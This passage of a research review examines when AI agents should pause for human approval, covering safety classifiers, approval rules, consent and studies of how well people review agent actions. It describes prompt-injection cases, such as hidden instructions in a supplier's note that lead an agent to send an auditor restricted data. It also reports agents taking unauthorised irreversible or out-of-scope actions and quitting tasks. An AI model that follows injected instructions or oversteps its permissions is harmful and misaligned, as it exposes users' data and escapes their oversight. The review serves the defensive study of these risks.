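SURE-Act was then tested on 89 new groups of tasks. It raised the average score by 0.058 for an agent built on Qwen3-4B, 0.022 for Qwen3-8B and 0.025 for Qwen3-14B. The first two gains could be due to chance after accounting for differences between groups of tasks. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act was not clearly better than a simple schedule that intervened about as often and always with the same kind of action. The rate of unauthorised irreversible actions rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the tests where it was reported.

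The controller was also bad at identifying when it needed a person. It asked the user at only 0.36% of decision points. The researchers made 24 pairs of test cases in which a search could find the missing fact in one version and only the user knew it in the other. SURE-Act preferred searching in both versions of every pair.

Its training data had only one rollout per action, which can be especially misleading about rare harm. In an example from the paper, one action beats another by 0.1 in 89% of comparisons and loses by 0.9 in the other 11%. The second action is better by 0.01 on average, but the first wins most single comparisons. More single-rollout comparisons would not correct the ranking, because the training method can rank the action that wins more often higher even when its losses are larger. A shortcut that usually saves a little time but occasionally destroys a file could be ranked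 too high for the same reason.

### Checks that predict harm

Other systems estimate directly whether an action is dangerous, so they don't need to see the harm occur in a rollout. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes a small model that checks each action before the agent takes it. The model keeps a running summary of the task and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It then scores both the immediate danger and the danger building up over several steps. For example, an agent might leak an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link, even though each step looks routine.

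DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate danger is high enough, and holds it if the combined evidence passes a second threshold. The researchers set the second threshold so that only a small share of a set of safe runs scored above it at any point. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, so it could run at every step.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. These rates match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set may have been very small. If there was one false alarm in 27 safe runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 16%.

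The model, trained only on SafetyDrift, did less well elsewhere. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. In a live test with an agent built on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness on the researchers' measure. It therefore seems better suited to adding checks than to replacing human approval of irreversible actions.

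In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another model to judge each action before the agent takes it. Their software generated pairs of runs identical up to a risky step, where one took an unsafe action and the other a safe one. It also generated harmless runs with the same tools, so that the model would not treat a tool as dangerous in itself, which is a weakness of rules based on the type of command.

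StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, while the agent's usefulness fell by 2.8 points. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, which includes harmful requests. The score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. In tests on recorded examples, StepGuard correctly classified 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones. Suppose these rates held in everyday use and one action in 100 were unsafe. In 10,000 actions, StepGuard would flag about 86 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 2,140 safe ones. Only about 4% of the flagged actions would be unsafe, so sending them all to a person would create a lot of unnecessary work.

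### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also stop when it recognises a risk itself. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 tasks with incomplete instructions, and another model simulated the tools. In one version, they told the agent only that it could quit. In another, they told it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

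One task was to withdraw all of a user's Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. In the paper's example, the agent with only general permission to quit notices the ambiguity but still sends the money to the first address. With the more specific instructions, it reasons that the transfer is irreversible and asks which address to use. As with Sophia Silva's flight, an outcome-variance gate would not have stopped the transfer if every rollout made the same choice and counted as a success.

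On a scale from 0 to 3, the specific instructions raised average safety by 0.39 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. General permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17.

| Model | Safety without quitting | Safety with specific instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1% |

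The small drop in helpfulness is less impressive than it looks. The scoring instructions gave 2 points out of 3 for quitting a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification, and they counted unsafe completion as unhelpful. Qwen3-32B, one of the models under test, did the scoring. The tasks were also chosen for their risks, so the results don't show how often these agents would quit ordinary work without good reason.

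### Fixed rules for listed actions

The simplest protection against a rare, permanent loss is to always require approval for certain actions. A rule that holds every permanent deletion for approval works even if no rollout has ever shown a loss, and it needs no simulator or confidence estimate.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations. Its agent can edit files in the user's project freely, but it must ask before it submits a computation, even if the user has turned off routine approval requests. It must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it could give itself more permissions by changing its own settings.

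*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a narrow rule on agents that often undid correct work when users falsely accused them of mistakes. The rule blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed the request a second time. This cut unnecessary corrections by about 72%, although the agents still often admitted to mistakes they had not made.

Broader rules interrupt people far more often. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded runs by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often each would have required approval. Their own rule requires approval for actions at levels R2 to R4, and for actions that could send data out after the agent has read any.

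| Rule | Requests in 1,209 runs without an attack | Successful runs with no request (out of 770) | Harmful actions held (out of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Ask based on reversibility and data exposure | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The last rule would have interrupted 85% of the successful runs at least once. Some of the requests may have been useful, because 439 of the 1,209 runs failed and a person might have caught some of the mistakes. The rule stopped 11 more harmful actions for approval than a rule that asks about every change, but only because it treated visiting a web page as a way to leak data. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore did little to reduce interruptions in this test.

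Too many approval requests can lead people to turn off the protection altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Requiring approval for a short list of actions with severe, permanent consequences is therefore easier to defend than requiring it for every change. More specific conditions can shorten the list further. For example, a deletion need not wait for approval if the software has just made a backup, checked that it works and confirmed that the agent can restore it.

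### When the decision belongs to the user

Some actions need the user's permission even if every rollout ends well, with no variance and no expected loss, because the decision belongs to the user. An agent might correctly predict that a user would enjoy an expensive holiday, but that doesn't entitle it to spend the user's savings. The same applies to sending a resignation letter or sharing medical records.

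The reason for the pause also affects whom the agent should ask. Someone with the relevant knowledge can help it avoid a mistake, but consent has to come from someone with the authority to decide. For example, an employee may know that nobody needs an old backup without having the authority to delete it.

Even when each of an agent's actions is permitted, the combined result may not be. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent prepares a file based on the detailed records, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The request passes every check because the agent is allowed to send the auditor a report, but this one contains information the user said not to share. The paper argues that approval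 requests should describe the combined consequences of the agent's actions and compare them with the user's original instructions.

Consent should also cover only what the person agreed to. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system that treats missing information and missing permission separately. A customer who explains why they might cancel an order has not authorised the cancellation. The system shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and the customer's confirmation allows that action once. If either changes, the system must ask again.

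Users can give some permissions in advance, such as allowing purchases under $20, so the agent doesn't have to ask about every small decision. Treating missing permission as only a penalty to weigh against likely success would be riskier. With SURE-Act's weights, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of success would justify up to an equal increase in the chance of an unauthorised irreversible action. A consent rule forbids such actions, however good the predicted outcome.

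## How well do people review the actions that agents ask them to approve?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises a harmful request. In an experiment with 1,053 people, about six in seven failed to recognise one. People did better in other studies, but in all of them they still let through a large share of the agent's mistakes.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

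Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that Claude Code now uses by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table combines the two sets of decisions.

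| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A human reviewer is most useful for catching what the software misses, but the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Sending every command to both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse as sessions got longer, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, where people take less care as requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

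People may have reviewed actions less carefully in the test environment than they normally would, because they had no project of their own at risk and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. But people who know that someone is evaluating them also have a reason to take more care than usual.

The study covered one product, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% means little without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic does not report for this experiment.

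### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be right, but plans also differ from commands in that they are written in ordinary language and come before the agent has changed anything. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for something different, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a mistake. To find out whether people review plans better, researchers would have to plant known faults in them, as Anthropic did in commands.

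Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the software to stop asking about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

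However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer interviews on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions just as well as the classifier does.

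### An independent test of the classifier

The classifier did much worse when the danger was less obvious. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each task listed the items the agent could change. The researchers recorded every action an agent submitted to its automatic checker.

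| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It was also inconsistent when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions, approving 10 in one run and 16 in another.

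These results don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because they involve a different kind of action. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to a colleague. The task's rules allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of the agent's earlier tool calls, so no checker, however capable, could have applied it.

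Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's checker approved 8% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of authorised actions, down from 42%. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

A human reviewer has an advantage here because the user who wrote the request knows whose files the agent may delete, just as the employee in the cloud-storage example knows which project is live. But one sentence at the start was as effective as catching every bad deletion later, and it interrupted the user at most once.

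### Asking less often

If fatigue is the main problem, people should reject more bad actions when they receive fewer requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

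One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had not cleared in advance, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
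|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not lead to more refusals. People who received fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 seconds in the other group, but a larger share of their prompts concerned questionable actions. They still approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than the other group did.

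The third group's results are harder to interpret. People who felt strongly about an action could ban it in advance, so those who later saw a prompt about it were probably more willing to approve it. This can't explain the whole difference, because more overreaching actions went ahead in this group even after counting the banned ones. Yan also put all of the last participants in this group, so assignment was not fully random.

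The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and even the busiest group saw only 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, so Yan's results don't rule out a benefit from sparing people long runs of requests. They do suggest that showing people fewer requests isn't enough to make them refuse more often.

Some approvals may also have been reasonable. Between 84% and 100% of people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates for the three groups are 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before.

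Yan's participants rejected far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of raw commands. They also saw more bad requests, since at least seven of every 18 in the first two groups went too far, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Either difference could have helped, but the studies also involved different people and different kinds of harm, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

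People were reluctant to settle permissions in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences that worked so well in their study, and those sentences were about a single task. Users may find it easier to say which files an agent may delete today than to set a rule for all deletions.

### Checking without finding the mistake

People can put effort into a review and still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in a third it had a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and in a third it had a mistake that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned all the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

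Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They went beyond the required tests in 65 tasks, checked something relevant to the requirements in 40, and produced evidence that revealed the mistake in 35. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35.

One hidden mistake made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, or by reading the code closely. An approver faces much the same difficulty when a command looks correct but the problem is in a detail the prompt doesn't mention.

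Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the mistake. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the mistake remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they didn't. Asking reviewers at an approval gate whether they are sure will therefore provide little information about whether they missed a mistake.

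A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden mistake. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The effect of feedback may last longer. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the gain.

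These people were reviewing finished code with no time limit, which is a bigger job than allowing or rejecting one action. Developers seem to prefer this kind of review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring while an agent worked and relied more on choosing settings beforehand, planning with the agent, and checking the results. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, the time available and how tired they were. When deciding on permissions, they also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

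### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents erode the abilities that oversight requires. They begin with the user's workload, which involves pursuing a goal while also judging each request, following a long plan and reading more output than anyone can absorb. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent.

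According to the same argument, people who delegate work for months also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. The better a machine handles routine work, the less practice its operator gets for the rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

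The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment and the study by Dissanayake and colleagues both support the claim that people miss a lot while appearing to review. Neither lasted long enough to show a loss of skill, and in the second, performance improved after feedback. For long-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. They present the training loop as a risk but do not measure it.

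Some proposed changes apply to the review software and others to the organisations that use it. An interface could ask reviewers to record their own decision before it shows the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't sway them. It could also group related actions into one review, or ask reviewers what assumption their approval depends on. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people do some of the work without AI, and stop rewarding speed where it discourages scrutiny.

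Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its swapped command. A company could use this method to measure its own reviewers' detection rate, which it needs to know to judge whether a pause is worthwhile. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

They also answer three objections. They respond to the claim that people will adapt, as happened with search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent asks for permission to act. They agree that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. They answer the suggestion that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has shown this yet and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They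 acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think more, which is a harder problem for their proposals than the three objections.

### What this means for choosing when to pause

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on how well people review the action. In the earlier backup example, waiting was better than deleting at once only if the employee would notice a needed backup more than about 9% of the time. Waiting would be worth $2.89 more than deleting at once at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, but $2.10 less at the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts. The dollar figures are invented and the testers were reviewing different actions, but the example shows how a long queue of requests could make a useful pause wasteful.

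An outcome-variance gate would pause for approval less often than a gate before every action, which should help with long sessions. However, if it used total variance, it would still pause many times needlessly. Reviewers would approve these actions without bad consequences and might come to expect the same of every approval. False alarms from a safety classifier such as StepGuard could have the same effect.

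The content of the request matters as well as its timing. An employee has little to go on when asked "Allow this command?" but knows the answer to "Which of these two projects has ended?" *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that could help an agent ask such questions. It sorts the record of a task into requests, actions and responses, keeps links to the original evidence, and passes the result to a language model that looks for decisions the user should check.

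It was tested on 100 real coding sessions, in which users' later feedback identified the decision that needed checking. The models saw only what came before that feedback. Two of the best, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 55% of sessions with the raw record and 61% with the sorted one. Three models working from raw records averaged 67% in the shortest third of sessions and 42% in the longest third.

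In one of five case studies, an agent was given a plan to improve both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases found) that didn't specify which took priority. The software detected this gap and asked the user, who chose accuracy. The interruption was worthwhile because only the user could settle the question. But the monitors in the main experiments were language models, so the scores don't show whether this kind of evidence helps people make better decisions.

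### Showing reviewers how the task might end

Rollouts could supply part of the explanation. Instead of a raw command, the employee might see that half the simulated runs archived the Harbour project and the other half archived a project with nearly the same name. The proposal by He and Lim to show people simulated futures had not been tested on users, but a tutoring experiment gives some idea of how people respond when they know how an attempt ends.

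Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, asked 50 people to act as teachers for a language model solving brain teasers. Half read its reasoning a little at a time and could step in at any point with a written message. The other half read the whole attempt before deciding whether and where they would have stepped in. The researchers gave the same puzzles to four stronger language models.

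| | Stepped in, reading as it went | Stepped in, after the whole attempt | Stepped in on attempts that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 79% | 37%, then 40% |
| Language models | 94% | 71% | 72%, then 0% |

The last column gives the rate without the ending, then with it. Knowing the ending made the models much more selective, but people hardly changed. Some of the people's apparently needless interventions had a purpose, though, because a teacher has reasons to speak up that an approver doesn't. Of the 12 made after reading a successful attempt, four praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step.

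An approver would also see several possible outcomes instead of one completed attempt, and would be deciding whether to allow an action, not how to teach. With only 25 people in each condition, the experiment is weak evidence against showing rollouts, but it is a reason to test the display with real reviewers before assuming that more information will make them more selective.

Such a display could also mislead. If every rollout archives the wrong project and the scoring program counts each as a success, the employee sees ten good outcomes and has less reason to question the action. Recording a decision first, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would help. The employee could enter which project has ended before the gate shows the simulated outcomes.

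## How can spread, stakes and the cost of interrupting be combined in one rule?

A pause is worthwhile when the expected benefit of a review outweighs the burden of the interruption. Rollouts can help estimate the benefit. The burden depends on who gets the request, what they were doing and how many requests they have already handled.

### What an interruption costs

The most obvious drawback of an interruption is the time it takes from the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a user study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds when the screen showed only a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when it also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. These figures don't include the time people need to get back into their own work.

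The cost of interrupting someone varies through the day. In *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) estimated it from users' computer activity, the sights and sounds around them, and their online calendars. An approval gate could use such an estimate to hold a request until a meeting ends, if the action can wait.

The agent also stops working while it waits, and the wait can be much longer than the review if the user is away. But leaving all the checking to the end causes delays too. When an agent made a mistake, participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) read through its history from the beginning, corrected the error and redid the work. They didn't want to check every step either, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." The paper weighs the fixed time each check takes against the expected time to diagnose and repair a mistake later, so a more accurate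 agent needs fewer checks.

A pause may also make later reviews less careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes this hypothesis for future research, and the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed the project's attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from the first half of a session to the second. The radiologists' lower specificity means they raised more false alarms, so a tired approver might reject more harmless actions as well as approve more harmful ones.

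### Capping the number of questions

The simplest way to limit the burden of interruptions is to cap their number. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested caps in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, using agents built on eight language models. The agents handled customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, and shopped in a simulated store. Another language model played the customer, who started with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked for them.

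Each agent had a limit of one, two or three questions per task. After that, the software blocked further questions and the agent carried on without the answers. Logins and confirmations that the company's rules required didn't count towards the limit.

The researchers also measured how much attention the questions took from the user. They added up a cost for each question:

*A* = Σ (1 + *e* + *w*)

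Here the penalty *e* is the effort of reading the question. The penalty *w* is high when the question was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it. A language model scored both from 0 to 1.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward lost (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

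Without a cap, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task and scored 49.4 points on average. With a cap, they kept 86% to 94% of that score, but these percentages understate the loss because agents that asked nothing still scored about 35. Agents limited to one question gained only half as many points from asking as agents without a cap.

A cap of three questions removed questions that added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. The cap therefore benefited users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention. The best cap also depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues counted each unit of attention as a loss of three points, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a cap of one.

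A cap doesn't determine which questions an agent asks. In another version, the agent's own model checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. The check reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%. It removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below out of 10, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. Without the record, the check lowered the reward for the same demand on the user's attention.

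Used alone, a rule that weighed each question's estimated information gain against a cost did not reduce attention cost. In a follow-up on three GPT models, agents that combined this rule with a cap earned 4.6 fewer points than agents with the cap alone, at equal attention cost. Any combined rule therefore risks doing worse than a simple cap if its estimates are poor.

Needless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they had a preference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time, and the one with more words in its questions more tiring only 57% of the time, close to chance. An unnecessary approval request may therefore burden the user more than a useful one that takes just as long. However, the annotators only read the conversations and never had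 to stop their own work to answer.

Budgets are harder to apply to approvals than to questions. An agent that runs out of questions has to guess the customer's preference, but one that runs out of approval requests has to take the next action without review or stop the task. Actions that always need consent must therefore stay outside the budget, as the required confirmations did in this experiment.

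### When more review lets more harm through

A cap does not account for differences in review quality. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The test used 125 coding-agent actions that Turan had labelled by hand: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should not have run at all. A language model scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100, and the software sent every action scoring at or above a threshold to the simulated reviewer.

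After *ℓ* reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and 20% after 65 or more.

| Capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
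|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also adds to the reviewer's queue, and a tired reviewer approves more dangerous actions. In the simulation, the share of dangerous actions that got through was 13 to 17 percentage points higher when the reviewer checked every action than when they checked 64% to 72% of all actions.

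This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured on people. The assumed reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers during a session. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than an agent would normally propose. The 64% and 72% figures therefore don't show how often an agent should pause for approval in real use.

Reviewing fewer actions also helps only if the software can tell which ones are mostly safe to leave out. If it chose at random, Turan's formula would favour reviewing everything, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while those that skip review are never caught. Reviewer fatigue makes a good signal for choosing actions more valuable, but doesn't by itself justify asking for approval less often.

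Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's model, a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. The paper's method, FALCON, counts the cases a person has handled and learns how to divide images between that person and a classifier. It outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, but the tests used simulated people whose accuracy followed the same formula as in training.

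Mou and colleagues' system learns from the reviewer's recent results instead of fixing the curve in advance, and it hands over a case when the reviewer seems more likely than the model to be right. They also used simulated reviewers, some with accuracy curves taken from real image labellers. The system requires feedback on whether recent decisions were correct, which is rarely available at an approval gate. Planted requests with known answers could provide some of that feedback.

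### The combined rule

A combined rule estimates intervention value for the person who would actually get the request, at their current workload. The agent pauses if

*L*₀ − *L*₁(*ℓ*) > *c*

Here *L*₀ is the expected loss if the agent goes ahead, *L*₁(*ℓ*) is the expected loss if the action is first checked by someone who has already done *ℓ* reviews, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same condition in general terms.

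For a reviewer who can allow or reject an action, the left side can be written out. Suppose the action would cause a loss *H* with probability *p*. The reviewer rejects a share *r*(*ℓ*) of harmful actions and a share *w* of harmless ones, and each needless rejection costs *D*. If rejecting a harmful action prevents the whole loss,

*L*₀ − *L*₁(*ℓ*) = *p* × *r*(*ℓ*) × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D*

No single source can supply all these numbers.

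| Quantity | Possible source |
|---|---|
| *p* and *H* for common losses | Rollouts |
| *p* and *H* for rare losses | Incident records and recovery costs |
| *r* and *w* | The reviewer's answers to planted requests |
| *D* | The extra work after earlier rejections |
| *c* | Review times, waiting times and the user's schedule |

Under this rule, rollouts help estimate common losses, and high between-action variance can mark the steps where the other quantities are worth estimating, but a wide spread doesn't trigger a pause.

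Fixed rules take priority over the calculation. If a company requires consent for a type of action, the agent waits for it however small the calculated gain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly recommends dividing actions by risk into those that go ahead automatically, those that need approval and those that are never allowed. The combined rule applies only to actions that the company has neither banned nor made subject to consent.

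### The storage example in minutes

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes in total. The company measures losses in minutes of work and has no fixed rule about deleting backups.

The agent's search query has a 50% chance of wasting 10 minutes. The user has no better idea than the agent which wording will work, so the expected loss is 5 minutes with or without a review, and the gain from a review is 0.

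The agent also has a 50% chance of archiving the wrong project, in which case the team would lose 60 minutes, so the expected loss is 30 minutes. Asking a user who picks the right project 95% of the time reduces the expected loss to 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, a gain of 27 minutes.

The backup has a 2% chance of being the only good copy of something that would take 1,000 minutes to recreate, so the expected loss from deleting it is 20 minutes. If the user notices the problem 17% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands early in a session, the review saves 3.4 minutes on average. At the 5% rate seen after 50 or more prompts, it saves 1 minute. Both figures assume that the user never rejects a harmless deletion.

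| Decision | Gain from review | Gain minus the interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | 0 | −2 | Continue |
| Project choice | 27 | 25 | Pause |
| Backup, alert reviewer | 3.4 | 1.4 | Pause |
| Backup, tired reviewer | 1.0 | −1.0 | Continue |

The last row is a poor reason to delete the backup. The expected loss is still 20 minutes, and the tired reviewer would prevent only one minute of that loss. The company would do better to postpone the deletion until a rested reviewer is available, or to have the software make and check another copy first. The rule compares only pausing now with continuing now, so it needs to include these other options whenever an action can wait.

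A more informative request could also make the pause worthwhile. The volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description. They approved 24% when the screen also showed the original instructions and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, but they took 17 seconds longer. For the backup, each 10-percentage-point increase in detection would save 2 minutes.

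That improvement may be smaller in practice, because half the requests in the study were unsafe. Participants with the fuller screen also rejected 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8%. Most of the benefit came from the added information, and the difference between the fuller screen and a plain log of the same facts could be due to chance.

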